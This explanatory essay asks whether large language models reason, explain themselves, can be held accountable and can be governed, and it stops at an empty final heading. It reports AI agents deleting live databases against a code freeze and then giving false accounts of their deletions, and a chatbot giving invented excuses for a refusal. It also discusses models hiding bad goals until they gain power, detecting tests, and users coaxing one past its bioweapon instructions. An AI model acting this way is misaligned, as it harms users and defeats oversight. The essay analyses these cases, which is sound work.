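# Whether large language models can reason, explain or be held accountable, and whether they can be governed

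## How language models answer, and what the disputed words mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) of text. Its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. People use them to answer questions, write software and prepare decisions about other people, and have long disagreed about whether anyone can govern such systems. Critics hold that an LLM is ungovernable because it produces fluent text without judging it, explaining it or answering for it. Others reply that people can test, constrain and monitor the output whatever goes on inside the model. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from using "reason", "explain" and "accountable" in several senses.

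*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange from November 2024 that illustrates most of the problems. A user asked the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot, which was running Meta's Llama 3.1 model, for links to its sources. The chatbot replied that it could not provide any. When the user asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sites. The user objected that these excuses made no sense. The chatbot then dropped both and said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had an instruction against direct links. It added, "I shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality," and then apologized.

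The chatbot may have reasoned its way to the copyright answer, since copyright is the kind of consideration a person might raise, or it may have produced the sort of excuse that usually follows such a question. It is also unclear whether it explained itself, because it gave two different accounts of one refusal and the user could check neither. The apology was worded as if the chatbot were taking responsibility for the wrong account, but the user could take a complaint only to companies. The questions of reasoning, explanation and accountability can have different answers. If the second account was true, for example, the chatbot did eventually explain its refusal, but nobody had answered for the false explanation before it.

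### From a prompt to a reply

An LLM is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens, up to some maximum length, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary (*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, 2026). Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability given the tokens before it, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a trained model given "To be or not to" might rate "be" highest. To write a reply, software repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text.

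To pick a token, the software can either always take the most probable one or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the only candidates at T = 1 are "walk" at 0.9 and "drive" at 0.1. At T = 0.5, "walk" rises to about 0.99, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top candidate approaches 1.

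"Walk" and "drive" come from a puzzle that spread online in early 2026. Someone wants to wash a car and the car wash is 50 metres away; should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but the chatbots people tried mostly recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a version of the question to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times under each of several conditions. Jo set the temperature at 0.7, since at zero each condition would have tended towards all right or all wrong. Given only the question, the model answered wrongly in all twenty runs. When Jo added a role description and some facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, the model answered correctly in six runs out of twenty. The weights and the prompt were the same in all of those twenty runs, so any single answer is one draw from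 a distribution.

Jo's most successful single addition required the model to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, and the model then recommended driving in seventeen of twenty runs. In all seventeen, the sentence stating the task was about getting the car to the car wash; in the three failures, it was about the person. In all these systems, each token the software picks becomes input for the tokens after it, so a sentence about the car makes "drive" a more likely continuation. Jo's result comes from twenty runs of one question on one model, so it is little evidence of how well the trick would work on other problems.

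Marina Danilevsky, a researcher interviewed for IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, points out that telling a chatbot about its mistake does not retrain it. The model's weights stay the same until developers run a separate training cycle. Within the conversation, the correction gives the model more text to build on, which can work well. After a wrong answer to the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model recovered in 95% of cases, though Jo concedes that this was a leading question.

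None of this yet explains the apologies. Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of prompts with good responses. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the next stage, in which people rank the model's outputs, a second "reward" model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the LLM towards outputs that score well. Magnus and colleagues attribute the apologies to echoes of how humans talk. Human raters presumably like polite admissions of error too, though that is a guess. LLMs can apologise even when they have made no error. The blog AI Weirdness shows ChatGPT apologising, in a new chat with no history, for having advised the user to trade a cow for three beans.

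Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also built reasoning models, which are LLMs trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text called a chain of thought before they answer. In a common version of the training, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training adjusts the weights to make the token sequences that led to correct results more likely. Special markers separate the output into a reasoning trace and a final answer, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) labels R and A. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, does only a fixed number of processing steps for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that transformers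 with a chain of thought can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers that must answer in a single step.

The phrase "just a next-token predictor" accurately describes the loop by which an LLM generates text. Concluding from it that an LLM cannot reason commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They object that this argument ignores later training, which optimises for things other than predicting text, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* notes that people still disagree on how much difference the reinforcement learning in that later training makes. Refuting the argument does not show that LLMs can reason.

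### Three things people mean by "reasoning"

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions in the research literature and concludes that what researchers mean by "reasoning" "is not clear at all". Most uses, though, fall into one of three groups.

Some people define reasoning by results, so a system reasons if it correctly solves problems that require inference, including unfamiliar ones. By this definition, a system that writes a valid proof in a mathematics competition has reasoned successfully, while one that tells someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car has failed to reason.

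Others use "reasoning" to mean an inner process, and philosophers disagree about which process would qualify. Millière and Buckner's example of a demanding account is Paul Boghossian's, which requires a thinker to take the premises to justify the conclusion. If LLMs have no beliefs, they cannot do this, whatever their test scores. More permissive accounts depend on the kind of computation involved. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" relies on an association between those particular words, whereas the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" applies in the same way whatever P and Q are about. If a network had learned a procedure of this general sort, one could argue, without first settling whether it has beliefs, that it reasons.

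In the third usage, "reasoning" means the visible chain of thought. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, combines the second and third usages in one scheme, in which a model produces a series of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on them. Reasoning is "explicit" if the steps come out as text and "implicit" if they stay in the network's hidden states. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats the text and the hidden states as competing explanations of the benefit from reasoning, and adds a third, that the benefit comes mainly from extra computation in whatever form. If the benefit comes from the written steps, changing a relevant step should change the answer. If it comes from the amount of computation, other ways of using the same amount should help about as much. If it comes from hidden states, intervening on them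 should change the answer even when the text doesn't describe the process. Wang favours hidden states as a working assumption, but grants that many experiments change all three at once.

A model can state the right consideration and still give an answer that conflicts with it. In roughly a tenth of Jo's failures, the model wrote that the car needed to be at the car wash and then recommended walking anyway. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible premise obscured by distracting numbers. On 44% of them, the model GLM-5.1 recognised the problem in its output and carried out the impossible task regardless. Wu and colleagues selected questions that had already made a strong model fail, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use. The opposite also happens. Millière and Buckner report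 experiments in which models trained on invalid or nonsensical reasoning traces still reached correct answers, sometimes more often than before.

### Explaining, justifying and answering for

A user can ask an LLM to explain a subject, such as why the sky is blue, or to explain its own answer, such as why it recommended walking. Anyone can check an answer to the first request against a physics textbook. The second request calls for a self-explanation, a statement of why the model gave the answer it did, and checking that requires evidence about what happened in the network. A self-explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer, and it can be plausible without being faithful.

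In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, a male of 17, a female of 28 and a male of 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led to the original choices. DeepSeek V4 did worst when the answers came with no background. It got 23% correct, where guessing would give 33%, and its average stated confidence was 88%. It also produced the most self-critical explanations. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used some form of the word "stereotype" and 108 began by thanking the user.

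Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. That may be right, but the study shows only that, for three texts on a single topic, an articulate diagnosis can accompany very poor answers. The diagnosis of "stereotyping" could well be correct, since DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's rather formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 such sessions. Testing whether the diagnosis was faithful would require changing the supposed cause, such as the formal tone, and checking whether the answer changed.

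A justification consists of reasons that support a claim, regardless of who gives them or how the claim came about. "Drive, because the car has to be there" justifies driving equally well whether a neighbour or an LLM says it. A claim can therefore have a good justification even if the model's account of how it arrived at the claim is false. A faithful explanation may also fail to justify the answer. For example, "The answer was 'walk' because questions about short distances usually end that way" could be exactly true without giving anyone a reason to walk.

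To be answerable is to be open to another party's demand for one's reasons and able to meet it. Accountability is answerability together with liability to sanction, correction or a duty to make amends. A case from July 2025 shows that an apology can come without accountability. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized*, reports that an agent (an LLM with tools that let it act) from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its output attributed the deletion partly to panic at empty query results. The output also said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it, according to the software writer Vanlightly in *Remediation*.

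Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, as Fortune (2025) reported, announced that test databases would be automatically separated from live ones. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Magnus and colleagues argue that accepting an apology presupposes that whoever offers it is accountable and can commit to doing better. In this case the agent apologized, but Masad made the commitments and offered the refund. It is often less clear who is accountable. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) spreads accountability across the suppliers of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of outcomes and the end users. Theories of responsibility differ over how to divide it and whether a model could ever hold a share.

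### Three senses of "ungovernable"

A system is governable if people can keep its behaviour within limits and justify its decisions to those affected, and if someone answers for the harm it causes. "Ungovernable" can mean that any one of these conditions is not met, and writers do not always say which.

The first complaint is that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. When the founder asked why, the agent's reply, as quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, included the words "I guessed instead of verifying." An instruction in a prompt is more text for the model to condition on, so it can make a forbidden action much less probable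 but cannot by itself make it impossible. Firm limits have to come from outside the model. For example, an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whatever tokens the model produces.

The second complaint is that nobody can justify the decisions to the people they affect, and the third is that nobody bears the consequences. The first two complaints apply to Replit's agent, since it violated a freeze and there was no good reason for the deletion, but the third does not, because Masad took responsibility.

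A hypothetical example separates these questions more cleanly. Suppose a city housing office uses an LLM to rank repair requests. In one arrangement, an official reviews the rankings, gives tenants reasons based on published criteria, and reverses any ranking the criteria don't justify. The city pays for mistakes. Nobody can guarantee that a burst pipe will never be ranked below a dripping tap, but tenants get reasons and someone is accountable to them.

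Suppose the office now removes the official and has ordinary software enforce a ten-day limit on every repair. The model then decides only the order of repairs within those ten days, and the city still pays for any harm. The software firmly limits how long the model can make anyone wait, but a tenant who waits nine days while a neighbour waits one can learn only that the model ranked them that way.

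In a third version, the model only fills in a form from each tenant's message, the tenant confirms it, and a public points table determines the ranking. The model's role is tightly limited, and everyone can see the reasons for the ranking. But the vendor's contract excludes liability and a statute protects the city, so a tenant whose ceiling comes down because of a flaw in the points table pays for the damage alone. Although a better table would make such losses rarer, the tenant would have someone to claim from only if the contract or the statute changed.

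## The case that language models cannot judge or be governed

The critics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They compared a language model to a parrot because it strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without regard to meaning. Much of the paper was about other problems, such as energy use and biased training data. Later that year, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues agreed that even the best models kept lapsing into parrot-like incoherence, but thought that scepticism about future models might be premature.

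In 2021, it was easy to find incoherence in the output of LLMs. They now stay coherent over long documents, so a critic needs an argument that holds even when the output is good.

### A walk through a graph of words

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, grant that LLMs often give the same answers as people, but argue that the process behind those answers is not judgement.

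They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Every token in the vocabulary is a point, arrows connect the points, and each sampled token is a step, so an answer is a path. The probabilities for each step are P(· | cₜ), where cₜ is the text so far. Temperature and similar settings change how often the path takes unlikely steps, but none of them makes truth a goal. Paths also tend to stay where the training text was dense, among common phrases and familiar framings. In their words, "What stabilizes is a distribution, not a meaning," though an onlooker may mistake this stability for a settled belief. On this account, true and false sentences differ only in probability, so hallucination is the system's normal operation rather than a fault.

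Quattrociocchi and colleagues then divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with an LLM's processing. They call the gaps "fault lines". People begin with perception and a social situation, while an LLM begins with text (grounding). People take in a scene, while software splits a string into tokens (parsing). People remember events and have an early grasp of how objects and other minds behave, while an LLM has only associations between words (experience). The other four stages are motivation, causality, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value, and the last three matter most for whether anyone could trust an LLM with a decision.

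Someone who understands why a roof leaks can predict what a new gutter will change, even if nobody has described that roof. A system that has learned only which words go together should do worse when a change breaks the usual pattern. As evidence, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which models did substantially worse on causal relationships that were hypothetical or new to the models.

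*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, summarises the best example for metacognition, a comparison of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, the human evaluators often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict. The models tended to classify the source confidently, even when the input explicitly flagged the uncertainty.

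That result should worry anyone who wants an LLM to screen evidence. It does not establish the much stronger claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines* that LLMs lack metacognition entirely and must always produce an output. An LLM must always produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know." Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such phrases are only more text and reflect no internal signal of confidence. They may be right about some models, but comparing ratings cannot settle a claim about what happens inside the network.

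The value fault line is about stakes. A person who makes a bad judgement may lose a job or a friend, and knows this beforehand. Replit's agent had nothing to lose when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database. This difference is real however LLMs work internally. It does not by itself show that an LLM's output is unreliable, since a smoke alarm also has nothing to lose and can still be reliable. But it does mean that the usual reason to expect care from a decision-maker is missing.

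### From "predicts text" to "has no model of the world"

Much of this case rests on the claim that LLMs operate on regularities in text, "not on representations of the world". Pretraining rewards only the prediction of text, although later fine-tuning adds other rewards. Concluding from the pretraining objective that the network represents only text is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Describing the model's behavior as a random walk makes that conclusion look safer than it is.

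In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) share the worry about fluent text but find the picture of an LLM tracing a path through a graph of tokens too coarse. In an LLM, the odds of the next token depend on the whole context and on representations that many layers build from it. If they depended only on the last token, "be" would be as likely after "The bakery is next to" as after "To be or not to". Quattrociocchi and colleagues include the context in their formula, but this weakens their conclusion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of a thousand tokens. No table could store the odds for all of them, so the network has to compute them, and the graph doesn't show what that computation involves. A calculator that prints "12 × 12 = 144" one character at a time is doing arithmetic, even though it also traces a path through a graph of characters.

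The best evidence about what the computation can involve comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's. Researchers trained a GPT model only on lists of moves, without any picture or description of the board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations is enough to recover the full state of the board with over 99% accuracy. Researchers could also control the model's outputs by directly altering its representation of the board, according to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), which shows that the model was using that representation to choose moves. Later work found similar representations in chess models and representations of geographic locations and calendar time in Meta's Llama-2.

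Othello is small and has exact rules, and a list of legal moves is enough to reconstruct the board. Hospitals and housing are much larger subjects without such exact rules, and text about them leaves a lot out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says only that next-token prediction on diverse enough data "may" teach a model how actions lead to consequences. *Predictive Statistics* adds that the tasks in these studies are too complex to show which statistical features of the data produce the representations, so it's hard to say where else to expect them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model can predict tokens very well without having a coherent model of the world.

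So the general claim that next-token predictors have no model of the world is false. But an LLM may still represent some things well and others badly or not at all, and it can write equally fluently about both. This weaker claim is enough to justify caution, but it makes the fault lines a matter of degree, to be measured for each model and task, whereas Quattrociocchi and colleagues wanted them to follow from the architecture.

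### Epistemia

Their other main idea, "epistemia", depends less on what happens inside the network. It is their word for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of checking whether a claim is true and well supported. Users of a search engine have to compare the documents it returns, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer, and they can feel informed without having compared anything. Corriere del Ticino's *Epistemia, nuova malattia* (2026) reports that Treccani, the Italian encyclopedia publisher, has recorded the term among the new words of the year.

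Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this harm does not depend on error rates. Suppose an official in a city housing office approves an LLM's ranking of repairs because the paragraph justifying it reads well. Even if the ranking is right, nobody has checked it, and the official would approve a bad one just as readily.

*AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) supports the part of this argument that concerns users. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with AI answered more questions, were right about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly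 twice as confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy and penalised mistakes, people sought and followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less than people who had no AI.

The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since the AI was certain to give bad advice on these questions. The disappearance of "I don't know" is more interesting, because people usually can't tell beforehand which questions an AI will get wrong. But it does not show that the architecture of LLMs is the cause. Wrong advice from a confident colleague or a printed answer key might have a similar effect, and payments reduced the effect, which suggests that the circumstances of use matter a good deal.

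Defining the problem so that accuracy cannot affect it also makes the critics' claim hard to test. In their essay of February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discuss LLMs that had produced correct proofs for some open mathematical problems. They attribute the proofs to fast search and recombination of known techniques, and note that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so obscurity can no longer explain their success. The claim about recombination could be made about any proof. Critics who make it should say what an LLM would do differently if it did judge.

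The proposals in *Epistemological Fault Lines* are fairly practical and do not treat LLMs as ungovernable. The paper recommends separating uses in which an LLM assists from those in which it effectively decides, and requiring human review with clearly assigned accountability when stakes are high. It also recommends telling users which checks a system did not perform, such as whether it consulted sources or could have declined to answer. Connecting an LLM to documents and tools is only a partial remedy, because it may reduce errors but also make the answers more persuasive. If LLMs can't judge, that is a reason to keep people in charge of judgement, and rules about where institutions use LLMs could do that.

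### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues for the stronger claim that nobody can reliably align an LLM with human values. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, summarises what he calls a proof of this claim from a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. The argument can be reconstructed as follows.

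1. To know that an LLM is safe, people must know how it will behave in conditions that have not yet arisen, including ones in which it has real power.
2. Everything researchers can observe, whether outputs in tests or activity inside the network, comes from a finite set of conditions up to the present.
3. Indefinitely many functions (rules that take a situation to a response) fit any finite set of observations. Some of them match safe behaviour in every observed case and depart from it later.
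4. If two functions fit the observations equally well, there is no good reason to believe that the model has learned one rather than the other.
5. Therefore no test shows which function a model has learned, and nobody can know that it is safe before it misbehaves.

Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth only until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie from then on. Every test before that moment gives the same result for both rules. That date has passed, but any later date would illustrate the same problem. Arvan thinks looking inside the network doesn't help. Anthropic has isolated millions of concepts in one of its models, but a component that has tracked honesty in every case so far could do something else next year.

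The argument adapts an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a future time T and it is green, or if nobody observes it before T and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both the prediction that emeralds first observed after T will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to justify predicting green rather than blue.

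If Arvan's argument works, it works against all induction. Bread that has always been nourishing might stop being nourishing tomorrow, and a bridge might follow the known laws of mechanics only until a particular lorry crosses it. The size of LLMs, which Arvan emphasises, makes no difference, since a thermostat's past behaviour also fits indefinitely many functions. If people can know that a bridge is safe, one of Arvan's premises is false.

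The weak one is premise 4. Let S be "always truthful" and let Rₙ be "truthful until day n, then starts lying". Before day n, both predict exactly the same evidence E, so by Bayes' rule

P(S | E) / P(Rₙ | E) = P(S) / P(Rₙ).

Arvan is right that the evidence leaves the odds between S and Rₙ where they started, but those odds need not have started even. In the *AI & Society* paper, he concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment because there are always infinitely more misaligned functions that fit the data, but counting functions does not give their probabilities. Suppose S starts at 0.9 and R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on start at 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125, halving each time. The probabilities of the infinitely many rivals then add up to only 0.1. Each day without a lie eliminates one of them, so after the first day S rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947.

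These numbers are made up, and real ones would be hard to justify. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, answers Goodman by appealing to the complexity of a theory's assumptions. He argues that complexity must be defined together with what counts as a direct measurement, because otherwise anyone could make "grue" look simple by inventing a language in which it is a basic word. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) also shows, mathematically, how much prior knowledge matters. It describes a family of artificial languages in which a hidden number m determines what the equals sign means. A learner who sees only assertions and does not know m cannot work out in finite time which of the languages it is dealing with, whereas one who knows m can reproduce the language directly. For neural networks, the corresponding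 knowledge would be a good theory of which functions training tends to produce, and researchers have only parts of one.

Arvan could accept all of this for bread and emeralds and say that LLMs are different. Unlike emeralds, LLMs can detect that they are being tested and adjust their answers, as he points out, and a system with bad goals would do best to hide them until it had power. "Behave well until it's safe not to" is a much more natural hypothesis than "behave well until midnight on 1 January", so it deserves a higher starting probability. This is his best reply, and it turns a proof into an empirical question about how often training produces systems that hide bad goals and how well tests catch them, which cannot be settled by counting the functions that fit the data.

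Research on arithmetic gives him some further support. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, their past sums fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. So real models can learn a function that, like quus, matches the intended one in every familiar case and then breaks. However, the break came at the edge of the training data rather than at an arbitrary point, and the researchers found it by trying longer sums.

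Testing the equivalent of a longer sum is harder when the new condition is power. No LLM has ever had power over humanity, as Arvan notes, and a test in which one controls simulated infrastructure is still a simulation. Researchers do have an advantage over Goodman's jeweller, because they have the whole mechanism. After training, an LLM's weights define a single function with no clock. The model could start lying on a certain date only if its input included the date or some sign of its new position, and testers can supply both. But they can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a model might distinguish a staged takeover from a real one. Arvan's case is strongest here, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about situations that differ from every test in a way that affects the outcome.

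Arvan concludes that people can align LLMs adequately only as they align each other, through "police, military and social practices" that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This approach does not require knowing which function a model has learned, but it does assume that incentives which worked before will work again, which is an induction like any other. Deterrence also requires that the model have something to lose. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that an LLM has no stakes in anything, a fine or a prison sentence gives it no reason to behave, although it gives one to the company that runs it.

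### Readable answers and unreliable guardrails

A more modest argument is that LLMs give clear answers, but people cannot get a reliable account of how the models arrived at them. Its proponent calls this problem "comprehension decay." A patient may not understand why surgery is necessary, but a surgeon does and can defend the decision. An auditor can check how much weight a conventional credit-scoring program gave to income. But when an LLM writes that it rejected an applicant because of debt, that explanation is also generated text, and the applicant cannot tell whether debt affected the decision. On this view, institutions cannot govern a system whose decisions they cannot trace, contest or justify, even if its output is perfectly readable.

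The evidence comes from the Symmetrian Index, a scoring scheme that the same person designed. It has five dimensions with three indicators each. It was used to score over a hundred responses each from GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in most cases a single person did the scoring. Claude got 5.0 out of 5 for comprehensibility and about 2.4 for reversibility. It scored 0.04 out of 1 on "trace hints", meaning whether a response reveals the reasoning behind it, and 0.02 on "auditability hooks", meaning mechanisms for institutional oversight.

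The sample is small, and the author calls the findings preliminary. A bigger problem is that the index scores the text of responses. Logs, appeal procedures and powers of reversal belong to the organisation that uses a model, so a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of them. A model could raise its "trace hints" score by writing a longer story about its reasoning, which is the kind of text that, according to the argument, people should not trust. The distinction between a readable answer and a contestable decision is sound without the index. Whether a given institution can contest an LLM's decisions depends on how it has set up its use of the model.

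Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, doubts that developers can make the models themselves safe. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he repeats a point he first made with Katie Conrad in January 2024, that every guardrail so far has been either too restrictive or too permissive. "Next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety," he writes, and he sees this as a problem with generative AI in general rather than with one company.

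It is hard to balance helping and refusing. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same question about a virus, and a guardrail based only on the question must help both or refuse both. But a librarian answering anonymous letters would have the same difficulty, so next-token prediction can't be the cause.

Marcus has another argument that does concern LLMs. In *LLMs* (June 2025), he pointed out that Anthropic had instructed Claude in its system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before a conversation) not to help anyone build biological weapons, but users could still coax it into helping. He concluded that Claude does not really understand its instructions and cannot keep to them. An instruction in a prompt only makes some responses more likely and others less likely, and a clever user can add text that reverses this effect, so a prompt is not a dependable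 guardrail. To show that there can be no dependable guardrail, Marcus would also have to rule out limits outside the model.

Marcus saw four options for society. It could keep adding data and prompts and hope for the best, shut LLMs down until someone solves these problems, make companies liable for major harms, or develop different architectures that follow instructions. He thought liability very unlikely in the United States, citing the veto of California's SB-1047, a bill that would have made companies accountable for catastrophic harm. His doubt was about politics, and liability would still work on companies whose models were unpredictable. The unpredictability might even make it work better, since companies could no longer leave others to pay for failures.

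Marcus hopes for new architectures that are more transparent and easier to instruct. He disagrees with Arvan here, although he quotes him approvingly on the endless run of AI safety embarrassments. If finite evidence can never show what a system has learned, a replacement for LLMs that also learns from data will face the same objection. Marcus's proposal makes sense only if people can inspect the new system's rules directly and have good reason to think it will keep following them.

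## The case for judging outputs and the practices around them

Marcus hopes for a successor to LLMs whose rules people can inspect. Cabitza and Colombo think critics who look for judgement inside the model are looking in the wrong place. They accept the warning about epistemia, in which plausible text replaces checking, but object to the comparison behind it.

One objection to the seven fault lines is that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, colleagues, a career and a library with a bare model, without the documents, tools, instructions and reviewers that usually surround one at work. People on their own also mistake correlation for cause, overstate their confidence and fail to suspend judgement. Much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and procedures that expose mistakes.

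Cabitza and Colombo also doubt that the stages of human judgement have counterparts in a model. Writing a legal argument by hand requires moving a pen, but the movement is not a poor version of legal interpretation, and studying the pen more closely would not show whether the argument is sound. A telescope does not see as an astronomer does, yet astronomers learn from it because they have settled how to use it, how to check the results and who is responsible for interpreting them. On this view, people should assess the whole sequence in which an LLM is one step, from the prompt and the generated text to interpretation, verification, use and responsibility for the consequences.

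### One model in two clinics

The main example compares two clinicians who use essentially the same model. One consults a general-purpose chatbot. The other uses a system that retrieves the relevant passages of an accredited clinical guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must also verify and countersign every statement before it enters the medical record.

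Even when both clinicians get the same correct dose, the guideline system has advantages that don't come from a difference inside the model. The clinician with the bare chatbot has only a number and a confidently worded paragraph, while the one with the guideline system can show a colleague the passage, and the colleague can dispute it. If a dose later turns out to be wrong, an investigator can find out whether the guideline was mistaken, the summary misstated it or the clinician signed without reading.

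Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat adding documents and tools to a model as only a partial remedy. Cabitza and Colombo agree that these additions give the model no beliefs, but point out that they change what the clinician can do. The critics see good practice as compensating for something the model lacks, whereas Cabitza and Colombo think any claim gets its support from practice, whether a person, an instrument or an LLM produced it.

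The two camps recommend much the same safeguards but disagree about whether good enough checks could solve the problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the architecture rules that out. That seems wrong for the guideline system, since epistemia is a failure to check and this clinician has checked, though the example assumes that the checking happens. A clinician who clicks "countersign" forty times an hour sees the same screen as one who checks, but has hardly more support than the colleague with the chatbot. The model's quality matters too, because the same checks will let more errors through if one draft in ten is wrong than if one in a thousand is.

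### Accountability without trust

Joanna Bryson reached a similar position in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), before chatbots were in wide use. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do. Software is not a peer, so by this definition people cannot trust it. More importantly, she thinks they should not need to, because engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, and the law can hold the people behind it to account when it causes damage.

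Bryson answers the objection that learning systems are too complex for this by comparing them to banks and governments, which are also complex. The people who run these institutions also learn and act autonomously, and their brains are harder to inspect than any software. Societies have held such institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. She wants software developers to log what code they write and which data, libraries and hardware they use, to test systems before release, and to monitor them afterwards. She thinks an organisation that cannot prove it took this care should be liable for the harm.

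Bryson also opposes giving AI systems legal personhood. Penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that a penalty would deter in that way. An AI "person" would be "the ultimate shell company", to which its owners could shift their obligations. She thus agrees with the critics that AI systems have nothing at stake, and concludes that liability must fall on someone who has something at stake.

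Her argument needs some adjustment for LLMs because she was writing about systems with an assigned task, whose failure rate engineers can estimate. A chatbot may get a question about kidney medicine and then one about a lease, and its error rate on one is a poor guide to its error rate on the other. Whoever deploys it has to measure the error rate for each use separately.

Her best example is the fatal crashes of driverless cars. Within a week of each, she writes, the public knew what the car's sensors had detected, how its software had interpreted the readings and why the car had acted as it did. A log of an LLM's prompts, outputs and tool calls shows what happened and can show who authorised it, but it usually does not show why the model produced its output. Such a log may be enough to decide who should pay for the damage but not enough to prevent the same failure from happening again.

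### Does a correct answer need reasons behind it?

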